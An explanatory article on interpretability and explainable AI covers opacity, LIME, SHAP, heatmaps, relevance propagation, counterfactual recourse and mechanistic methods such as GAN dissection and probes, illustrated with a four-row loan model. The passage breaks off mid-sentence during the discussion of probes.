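# Interpretability methods and whether they explain AI to its users

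## What is a black box, and what should an explanation of it do?

Machine learning is a way of building a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. The fitted program is called a model. Banks use models to score loan applicants, hospitals to predict illness, and courts to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. A model is a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. The field that tries to explain black-box models is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

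The field has never settled on one definition of interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton reviewed the literature and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas, and that many papers call a method interpretable without specifying in which sense.

### A loan model with four scores

Suppose a bank's model takes two yes/no inputs: whether the applicant has a high income and whether they have a long credit history. It returns a score between 0 and 1, and the bank approves applicants who score 0.55 or more.

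| High income | Long credit history | Score | Bank's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.2 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 0.3 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 | Approve |

An applicant with a high income and a short credit history scores 0.5, and the bank refuses the loan.

Anyone who has the table has the whole model and can easily check any proposed explanation of the refusal against it. But the table does not show which of several true statements is "the reason": the history was too short, the income was not enough without a longer history, and the bank set its threshold above 0.5.

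Real scoring models take many more inputs. Thirty yes/no inputs would already need a table of more than a billion rows.

### Why reading the parameters is not enough

The developers of a real model choose its general form, the learning algorithm and the data, which for a loan model would be records of past applicants and whether each repaid. As the philosopher Carlos Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), they do not usually choose the parameters, the numbers that determine how inputs turn into outputs. Those are set during training.

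In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, training typically begins with parameters at random values. The algorithm runs the model on past applicants and computes a loss *L*, a number that measures how far the scores fall from what actually happened. For each parameter *w* it then works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves *w* a little in the direction that lowers it:

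$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here η is a small step size. The algorithm repeats this over the data until the loss stops falling much. In today's large models, it adjusts billions of parameters. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a web of connections that no human can easily decipher.

The developer can print out every one of these numbers, but it is hard to know what to do with them. In some models, the numbers can be interpreted fairly directly. A logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by one weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so each weight gives the strength of association between one input and the outcome. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a motive for using this kind of model.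 A deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of simple units, called neurons. Each neuron combines the outputs of the layer before it and applies a nonlinear function, so the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of many others.

That interaction is one of two reasons Zednik gives for thinking that knowing the parameters is not enough. The other, which seems deeper, is that networks often learn to represent abstract properties of their data that do not correspond to any individual parameter, and that these properties matter more than the weights for explaining the model's behaviour.

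*Correction to the sentence above, which I garbled: it should begin "The other reason goes deeper: networks often learn to represent abstract properties ..."*

Zednik observes that developers have all the values but are often the first to ask for further explanation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) quotes an apt comparison from the physicist Steven Weinberg. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, but nobody could find the temperature or the turbulence in it.

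Andrés Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, adds that developers introduce randomness into data selection and training. This helps explain why it is hard to say how a network came to have its parameters. It does less to explain why a single decision is obscure, since a trained scoring network will normally give the same applicant the same score every time. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls these two problems "learning opacity" and "prediction opacity", and argues that learning opacity remains even with full access to the learning mechanism.

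Researchers still disagree about how readable neural networks are. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who helped build the view that networks are black boxes, now thinks most neurons are readable, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disagrees. Even if Cammarata is right, explaining a model's refusal would still require working out how the readable neurons combined to produce it.

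### Opaque to whom?

The standard definition of opacity comes from Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations in science. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque because they run too many computations too fast for any human to examine.

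Zednik applies the definition to machine learning and takes a relevant element to be one that a person can cite to explain the system's behaviour. A system is then opaque to a person who does not know the facts that would explain what it does. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person, so the bank's four-score model can be opaque to the applicant but clear to the bank.

Claus Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never makes clear which elements of a process are relevant. If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist may well know them all, so it is not opaque, but if it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart also argues against letting each person's interests decide what is relevant, because a process would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it. Beisbart proposes instead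 that a method's opacity is the degree to which it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Zednik's version partly avoids the objection by tying relevance to a person's role, so that a refused applicant needs certain facts whether or not they are curious about them.

People can lack those facts for different reasons. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three sources of opacity:

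- deliberate secrecy by a company or a state;
- technical illiteracy, where a person could see the algorithm but could not read it;
- the characteristics of machine-learning algorithms themselves, and the scale at which they operate.

A bank can end secrecy by publishing its model, and teaching can reduce illiteracy, but neither does much about scale. Warren von Eschenbach argues in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021) that a deep network may never be transparent to anyone, even experts. The four-score model can be opaque only because of secrecy or illiteracy.

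### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the ways of making a model interpretable into two families. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works, and Lipton identifies three versions of it.

*Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. A person can easily do this with the loan table.

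*Decomposability* means that each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, has an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". These meanings can be misleading, however. In a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

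*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge on a single solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep learning.

By these definitions, simple kinds of model are not automatically more transparent. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and Lipton thinks a very deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

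A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be understood. It may be a sentence, a picture, or a set of similar past cases ("this tumour looks like these other tumours"). Developers can keep an accurate but opaque model and explain it afterwards, but the explanation may not show how the model works. Lipton warns that people who design explanations to satisfy an audience may produce plausible but misleading ones, deliberately or not. People also give misleading explanations of their own decisions. For example, admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership", which disguised racial discrimination.

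The vocabulary can confuse here, because Zednik speaks of rendering a system "transparent" by post-hoc analysis, whereas Lipton sets the two apart.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation, such as the complete loan table, covers the whole model. A local explanation, such as a statement of why this applicant scored 0.5, covers a single decision. Local explanations are easier to give for a complex model, but they may not hold for other inputs. Lipton gives the example of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive. Moving a single pixel may make the map look very different.

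### What people want explanations for

In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton complains that "technical solutions have arrived ahead of technical questions". Researchers cite doctors who demand explanations, but few researchers have asked doctors what they want. The term "explainable AI" is used for at least five different aims, and an explanation that serves one can be useless for another.

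The most straightforward use of an explanation is to find errors. Lipton recounts a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatic patients would have received less of the treatment that lowered their risk. To find the problem, someone had to look at what the model had learned in general. Accuracy tests on the same kind of data would not have exposed it, because the association was real, and neither would a local explanation for a patient without asthma.

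It is sometimes possible to detect discrimination without looking inside a system. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Von Eschenbach describes an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white ones. That comparison needs only the scores and what the defendants later did. Later analysts questioned ProPublica's conclusion about racial bias and raised other concerns that the tool's secrecy had hidden. Finding the source of a disparity is harder than detecting it from outcome statistics, particularly where a seemingly neutral input such as a postcode stands in for race.

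A person contesting a decision needs an explanation of that particular decision that a layperson can use. In a case described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of which personal data the assessor had used and how. Just handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. The same information can also help people game a system. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, which doesn't make them any more able to repay.

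Scientists also want to learn about the world from models that have found something they have not. Researchers trained a network called Deep Patient on 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients, and it predicted diseases such as schizophrenia better than simpler methods did. Von Eschenbach writes that because the network is opaque, the researchers cannot learn from it what causes a disease. They might not learn this even from an accurate explanation of the network, since these models learn associations, which need not be causal.

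Researchers have had some success in passing knowledge from a model to people. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes work by Been Kim of Google DeepMind, who had chess grandmasters study concepts from the program AlphaZero by solving board puzzles. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, though it is hard to judge how fully they understood the concepts.

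Of the aims researchers give for explaining models, gaining trust is the vaguest. Lipton observes that if trust means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. If trust means feeling at ease, a false but reassuring explanation could produce it. Páez adds that trust also depends on people's goals, resources and willingness to take risks, so better explanations do not necessarily increase it.

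Three philosophers have proposed what explanation should achieve. Páez argues that XAI should aim at understanding, which people can gain even from a simplified model that is not strictly true. Zednik argues that different people have reason to ask different questions about a system, and that an explanation succeeds when it answers its recipient's question. Von Eschenbach argues that trust in AI has to rest on the people and institutions around it as well as on the technology.

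## How do methods that explain a single decision work?

Most post-hoc methods explain one decision at a time. Some require only running the model on new inputs and reading the outputs, while others also use the model's internal calculations.

The four-score loan model is a convenient place to compare them, because anyone can check an explanation against the table. The applicant has a high income and a short credit history, scores 0.5, and needs 0.55. One formula reproduces the whole table. Let *i* be 1 for a high income and *h* be 1 for a long history, with 0 for "no" in each case:

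$$f(i,h) = 0.2 + 0.3i + 0.1h + 0.3ih$$

The last term is an interaction. It adds 0.3 only for applicants who have both features, so a long history adds 0.1 for someone with a low income and 0.4 for someone with a high income.

### LIME: fit a simple model nearby

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single case. Researchers call such an imitation a surrogate model. The question it answers is roughly "which features matter most to the score, for cases much like this one?" Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

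1. The analyst describes the input in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of an image. The complex model may use quite different features internally.
2. A program makes many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random, and runs the complex model on each copy.
3. The program gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance *D* from the original, using the formula exp(−*D*²/σ²). The analyst's choice of σ sets how fast the weight shrinks.
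4. The program fits a linear model to the complex model's outputs. Errors on heavily weighted copies count most, and only a few parts may have a slope other than zero. Those slopes are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the complex model, *z* is an altered copy, *z′* lists which parts that copy still has, π is the closeness weight and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

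Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was still right on 94% of held-out test posts, which could make it look trustworthy.

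The loan model has only four possible applicants, so random copies are unnecessary. If all four are weighted equally, the best linear fit is 0.125 + 0.45*i* + 0.25*h*. This surrogate gives the applicant 0.575, which would be an approval, although the model refuses the loan.

LIME would give more weight to cases closer to the applicant's. Suppose the applicant's own row has weight 1, the rows that differ in one feature have weight 0.5, and the row that differs in both has weight 0.25. The slopes become 0.40 for income and 0.30 for history, and the surrogate's score is 0.533, which is a refusal.

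Both surrogates rank income first. Yet for this applicant, gaining a long history would add 0.4, while losing the high income would subtract only 0.3. The surrogates get the order wrong because a linear model has one slope per feature and cannot represent an interaction. The rows for low-income applicants, for whom a long history adds only 0.1, lower the history slope.

A narrower neighbourhood would fix this. If each changed feature multiplies a sample's weight by 0.1 instead of 0.5, the slopes are 0.33 for income and 0.37 for history. The order flips once the factor falls below 0.2. But an analyst without the table would struggle to know that 0.5 was too large. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits its samples and showing the user the result. That is sensible, but it might not have helped here, since the surrogate with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 misses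 the applicant's score by only 0.033 and still ranks the features wrongly.

Linear surrogates generally have this difficulty. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) illustrates it with a borrowed example about insects. Someone who believes that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee will change their mind to "spider" only on hearing that it has eight legs *and* no wings. A list with one weight per feature cannot adequately show whether the belief depends on the legs, on the wings, or weakly on both.

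### Shapley values and SHAP: share out the score

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. To explain a model's score, analysts treat the features as the players and the score as the payoff. Each feature's Shapley value is the part of the difference between this score and some reference score that is attributed to it.

The calculation starts from a reference input, or baseline. It switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values and records how much the score moves at each switch. Because the result can depend on the order, the method averages over every possible order:

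$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, and *S* is a subset without feature *i*. *v*(*S*) is the score when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others count as absent. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

A model cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst has to decide what "absent" means. The simplest choice is to give an absent feature its baseline value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this Baseline Shapley.

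If the baseline is an applicant with neither feature, who scores 0.2, switching income to "high" raises the score by 0.3, which is income's contribution. History contributes 0 because both applicants have a short one. If the baseline is instead an applicant with both features, who scores 0.9, income contributes 0 because it is the same for both applicants, and history contributes −0.4.

The order matters only if the baseline differs from the applicant in both features. An applicant with a low income and a long history scores 0.3. If income switches first, the score rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.5 when history switches. If history switches first, the score falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.5 when income switches. Averaging each feature's change over the two orders gives +0.45 for income and −0.25 for history.

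| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Long history only | 0.3 | +0.45 | −0.25 |
| Both features | 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Average of all four kinds of applicant | 0.475 | +0.1875 | −0.1625 |

Every row is a correct calculation about the same decision, and its contributions add up to the gap between the baseline score and 0.5. The choice of baseline determines which feature is treated as responsible for the decision.

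The last row is close to what SHAP, the best-known version, would return if the four kinds of applicant were equally common. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the model's average output and measure how each feature moves the expected score away from it. This is a slightly odd explanation to give the refused applicant, who wants to understand the refusal but is told how each feature contributed to a score 0.025 *above* average.

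Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP on the grounds that only one way of dividing the score among the features has three attractive properties. The contributions must add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its share must not fall (consistency). They also showed that a regression like LIME's can recover the Shapley values if it uses the right weights. These weights are infinite for the case with every feature present and the case with none, which forces the linear model to match the score exactly, so a surrogate fitted this way could not give 0.575 to an applicant whom the model scores 0.5.

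An exact calculation has to cover every combination of features, and each added feature doubles the number of combinations. In practice, programs sample some of the combinations or orders of features, or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model, such as decision trees.

Sundararajan and Najmi object that the uniqueness result holds only after the analyst has defined what it means for a feature to be absent, and that different definitions give very different answers. SHAP's original definition fills in absent features using the cases in the data that share the known values. If two features are correlated in the data, this can assign some of one feature's credit to the other.

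*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) describes a removal firm's model that recommends every man and no woman, regardless of whether the applicant is good at lifting. In the data, every good lifter happens to be a man. For a man who lifts well, SHAP as originally defined assigns 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting. A version that draws absent values without regard to the known ones assigns 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progress of diabetes. The model used only three of its ten features, but the other seven all received some credit.

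Whether this is a mistake depends on the question being asked. The features carry information about the output, and if a method credits race in a model that uses only postcodes, that could be a useful hint that postcode stands in for race. But someone checking whether the removal firm discriminates needs to know what its model uses, and splitting the credit evenly between sex and lifting would mislead them badly.

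Merrick and Taly's remedy is to specify in the question which reference group the decision is compared with. They examined a model that predicts defaults on loans from the lending company Lending Club. The model gave one borrower a default score of 0.28, which meant rejection under a cut-off that accepted 15% of applications. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants only, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. The number of recently opened accounts contributed most in both comparisons.

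In the loan example, the only accepted applicants have both features, so this approach uses the baseline of 0.9 and attributes the whole shortfall to history. That seems to be the comparison a refused applicant cares about. The recipient has to know which baseline the analyst chose. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) recommends reporting the baseline with the attribution, because different baselines answer different questions.

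Averaging over many references can also hide a feature's influence. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day contributed almost nothing on average to one prediction, because its positive and negative contributions cancelled out. Yet it was the largest contributor in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

### Heatmaps: gradients and occlusion

In an image, each pixel is a feature, and a list of 50,000 scores is too long to read easily. Analysts instead colour the picture according to the scores, which gives a heatmap.

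One kind of heatmap is the saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it with the same machinery that trains a network, but they held the parameters fixed and worked out how the score *S* for a class, such as "dog", responds to a tiny change in each pixel of the image *I*₀:

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The brightness of each point on the map is the size of this derivative. For colour images, the program takes the largest value across the colour channels. Computing the map is very quick because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

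Simonyan and colleagues then used the maps to draw boxes around objects, although the network had learned only from labels for whole images. They entered a 2013 localisation contest and had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on locations. So the maps often fall on the object, but they do not show what the network recognised about it.

The loan formula has a gradient, unlike a table of yes/no answers. At the applicant's position, the gradient is 0.3 for income and 0.4 for history. This is the correct local order, which both of the wider LIME fits missed. However, a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. If a score has levelled off, its gradient can be close to zero for a feature that raised it a lot.

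Integrated gradients is a method that tries to deal with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x′* to the actual input *x*. As Sundararajan and Najmi set it out, the attribution to feature *i* is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

This method also requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline affects which features get the blame. For the loan formula, a baseline with neither feature gives +0.3 for income and 0 for history, the same as Baseline Shapley.

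Occlusion is cruder and easier to grasp. It measures how the classifier's score changes when part of the image is hidden. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object. The size of the square affects the result. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

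The grey square is a kind of baseline, because it replaces what it covers with something else. If "covering" a feature of the loan applicant means setting it to "no", then covering income lowers the output by 0.3, and covering history changes nothing because it was already "no". Occlusion can also miss features when any one of them would be enough on its own. If a model can identify a dog from either of two patches, covering one at a time changes its output very little.

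### Relevance propagation: trace the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation works back from the network's output to its input, assigning each part of the input a share of the output score. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers.

The method treats the score for the chosen class as the relevance of the output neuron. It divides that relevance among the neurons that fed the output neuron, in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies the method to words and states its underlying principle, that the relevance in every layer should add up to the original score.

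One common rule, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses for part of a network that classifies tissue images, is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\bigl(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\bigr)}\,R_j$$

*R* is relevance, and *z*ᵢⱼ is what neuron *i* contributed to neuron *j* in the next layer. The constant ε keeps the fraction from becoming too large when the contributions nearly cancel, but it also absorbs a little relevance at each step.

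Suppose a neuron has relevance 0.6 and received contributions of 3 and −1 from two other neurons. Ignoring ε, their shares are 3/2 and −1/2, so they receive relevance of +0.9 and −0.3. On the tissue heatmaps, red marks positive relevance, which is evidence for the class, and blue marks negative relevance, which is evidence against it.

An input whose value is 0 contributes nothing under this rule and gets no relevance. If the bank's network represented a short history as 0, the short history could never appear as a reason for refusal. This is a less obvious form of the baseline problem. Lundberg and Lee point out that relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron with a reference level, when all the reference levels are zero. Anyone who uses a relevance map has therefore chosen zero as the baseline, perhaps without knowing it.

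### Counterfactual explanations: find the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the usual example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The recipient does not need to know how the model works internally.

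To find such a statement, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for a new input *x′* that gets the desired score *y′* while staying as close as possible to the real input *x*:

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises distance. In practice the program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. To calculate the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This measure makes a change in income comparable with a change in age and tends to produce answers that alter only a few features.

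The changes a counterfactual proposes depend heavily on the distance measure. In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for changes that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. With ordinary squared distance, the search proposed impossible previous grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the distance measure they recommend, it left earlier grades alone and changed the exam score. For the two Black students in the example, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not have shown that the prediction was independent of race, because a counterfactual describes only some of the things a decision depends on.

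The loan applicant is one change away from the only approved row, the one with both features, so the counterfactual answer is "a longer credit history". This answer avoids the confusion over baselines and identifies the feature that matters most to this applicant. It would be bad advice for an applicant with a low income, because a long history would raise their score only from 0.2 to 0.3 and the bank would still refuse them. And because the method keeps the model fixed, it will never return another true answer, that the bank would have approved the first applicant with a threshold of 0.5.

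The larger problem is that the applicant may be unable to act on the explanation. For example, a credit history gets longer only with time. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes between why the bank refused a loan and how the applicant can get it in future. Researchers call an answer to the second question recourse. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines recourse as a counterfactual that alters only what the person can change and makes small changes to few features. Some features must stay the same, and others may change in only one direction.

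*ElliCE* (2026) lists historical records among the features that cannot change. If the bank's search obeyed that rule, it would find nothing for this applicant, because their income is already high, their history is fixed, and no approved row is within reach. Telling the applicant that they have no recourse would at least be honest. If the search ignored the rule, the applicant would get a true statement that they could act on only by waiting some years, and the bank might replace the model in the meantime.

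The statement might still help the applicant contest the decision, which Wachter and colleagues also want explanations to do. If the bank has overlooked an old account, the applicant can work out from "a longer credit history" which record to check.

Even when people can act on a counterfactual, it may not show them the easiest way to change the decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if the applicant saves 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to their balance, which is enough for approval. The raise in the salary counterfactual is more than twice what the applicant needs, because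 the method holds the balance fixed when the salary changes.

Karimi and colleagues conclude that advice should be based on a causal model, which describes how the features affect one another in the world. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causes out because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a customer. Both positions seem right for their own purpose, since a person needs a causal model to decide whether to look for a better-paid job but not to check a record for errors.

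### Similar training examples: show comparable cases

Another way to explain a decision is to show past cases that resemble it. Páez lists several versions in *Axe the X in XAI*. Similar examples are earlier cases like the one being decided, influential instances are the training records that most shaped the prediction, and prototypes are typical cases that represent a whole group. Páez notes that the approach works only if people can make sense of the data, but finds that its results are easier to understand.

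Which cases count as similar depends on how the program measures distance. It can use the trained model itself, as Mittelstadt and colleagues describe, so that two cases are close if the model treats them alike. In the loan example, if the score is the only measure of distance, the closest applicants to the one with 0.5, other than those with identical answers, are those with 0.3, even though they share neither answer with that applicant. They have a low income and a long history. If the program compares features instead, the closest applicants are those with 0.2 and 0.9, who each differ in one answer.

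The identical cases are probably more helpful. If the score estimates the chance of repayment, about half of past borrowers with a high income and a short history repaid. The bank could tell the applicant this, and many people would find it easier to judge than a list of weights. But it wouldn't tell the applicant whether income or history was the problem.

### Which methods people use

The clearest evidence of everyday use comes from American lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that companies typically rank the features with SHAP or LIME and list the top ones in a letter. The paper describes the practice as widespread but doesn't count lenders, so it is hard to say how common it was in 2025 and 2026.

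They also tested whether such letters would help people change the outcome. Using three public sets of consumer-finance records, they trained logistic regressions and two kinds of model that combine many decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. They then used SHAP and LIME to list up to four features for each refused person. On a set of home-equity loan records with logistic regression, 77% of the SHAP lists and 93% of the LIME lists contained no feature that the person could change on its own to win approval. For 22% of those refused, no change of any kind would have worked. On the largest set, with about 120,000 people, 47% of the SHAP lists and 66% of the LIME lists contained no such feature.

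Despite these figures, the lists may still have described the models correctly. Age can be a real reason for a refusal, but telling people about it does not help them get a loan. Cheon and colleagues call this "reasons without recourse". They propose scoring each feature by the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. For the loan applicant, income would score 0, and history would score 1 if it can change. If it cannot, both would score 0, and the letter should tell the applicant that nothing on the list will help.

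Research in 2026 continues along the same lines. *ElliCE* tests its search for counterfactuals on German credit records, and *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) works on training credit-scoring models so that different applicants need comparable effort to get approved. *OperatorSHAP* extends Shapley values to neural operators, networks that predict physical quantities such as heat across a whole region.

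Gradient heatmaps and relevance propagation need access to the inside of a network, and gradient methods do not work on the decision trees that Cheon and colleagues tested. Researchers have applied heatmaps and relevance propagation to photographs, tissue samples and text. However, it is much harder to find evidence that organisations routinely give such maps, or similar past cases, to the people affected by a decision than it is to find such evidence for SHAP and LIME.

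## What can be learned by looking inside a model?

A developer with direct access to a neural network can record its activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes an input. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that complexity stands in the way of a theory, since nothing about the learning process is hidden. Mechanistic interpretability tries to deal with that complexity by studying the internal features and computations that produce a model's behaviour.

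Early researchers mostly inspected neurons one at a time. They found some that tracked quotes, brackets or the length of a line of text, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes. These findings are correlations. To learn whether a neuron has any effect on the output, a researcher has to change its activity and see what happens.

The loan model shows why this matters. Suppose it is a small network with two internal units. Unit *u* is 1 when an applicant has both a high income and a long history, and 0 otherwise. Unit *v* simply copies the history input. The network then computes

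$$\text{score} = 0.2 + 0.3i + 0.1h + 0.3u + 0v$$

which gives the same four scores as before. Both units are more active for applicants with long histories, so someone who only watched them might label both "long history". But setting *v* to 0 never changes a score, while setting *u* to 0 lowers the approved applicant's score from 0.9 to 0.6.

### Feature detectors: switch off the trees

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made this move from correlation to intervention in networks that generate images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random numbers into an image of, say, a church or a living room. The layer they studied most had 512 units, each producing a small map of activity across the image.

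The researchers first looked for units that matched recognisable objects. A separate program marked where each object appeared in the generated images. They then enlarged each unit's activity map, kept only the strongly active areas, and divided the area where these overlapped the object by the total area covered by either. One unit in a network that generated dining-room images scored 0.34 for tables, even though the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint.

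A unit that lights up where there are trees might still do nothing to produce them. So Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off, by setting their activity to zero, and on, by setting it to a fixed high value. They defined the average causal effect of a set of units *U* on an object *c* as

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$$

where *s* marks how much of the object appears in the image. When they switched off the tree units in a network that draws churches, the trees disappeared and the buildings stayed. In later work, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), removing the 20 most tree-specific units cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images. The network filled the gaps with plausible walls and windows. Nearly half of the tree pixels survived, so those 20 units cannot have been the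 whole mechanism.

Some objects were harder to remove than others. In conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Bau and colleagues suspect that the network had learned that a conference room must have chairs. Adding objects also depended on the surroundings. Switching on the door units produced a door in a brick wall, in a style that matched the building, but none in the sky or on a tree. Some later part of the network must suppress the misplaced door, but the researchers could not say how.

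In about ten minutes, a person could also use the method to find 20 units that caused visual glitches. With these switched off, human judges preferred the new images 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when 20 random units were switched off.

Zednik draws three conditions from this work for calling something a feature detector: it must respond reliably to a feature, few other parts of the network may respond the same way, and it must significantly affect the output. In the loan network, *v* fails the last condition.

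### Probes: read out what the network holds

Many networks spread information across a whole layer, so no small set of their units meets Zednik's conditions. Researchers can still find this information with a probe, a small model they train to read a given piece of information from another model's activations.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, used probes to work out how a network does arithmetic. The network had 15 internal units and read expressions such as (5-((2-3)+7)) one symbol at a time. It could work out the innermost brackets first and store the unfinished parts for later. Or it could keep a running total and flip plus and minus signs as the brackets require. The two strategies need different numbers along the way:

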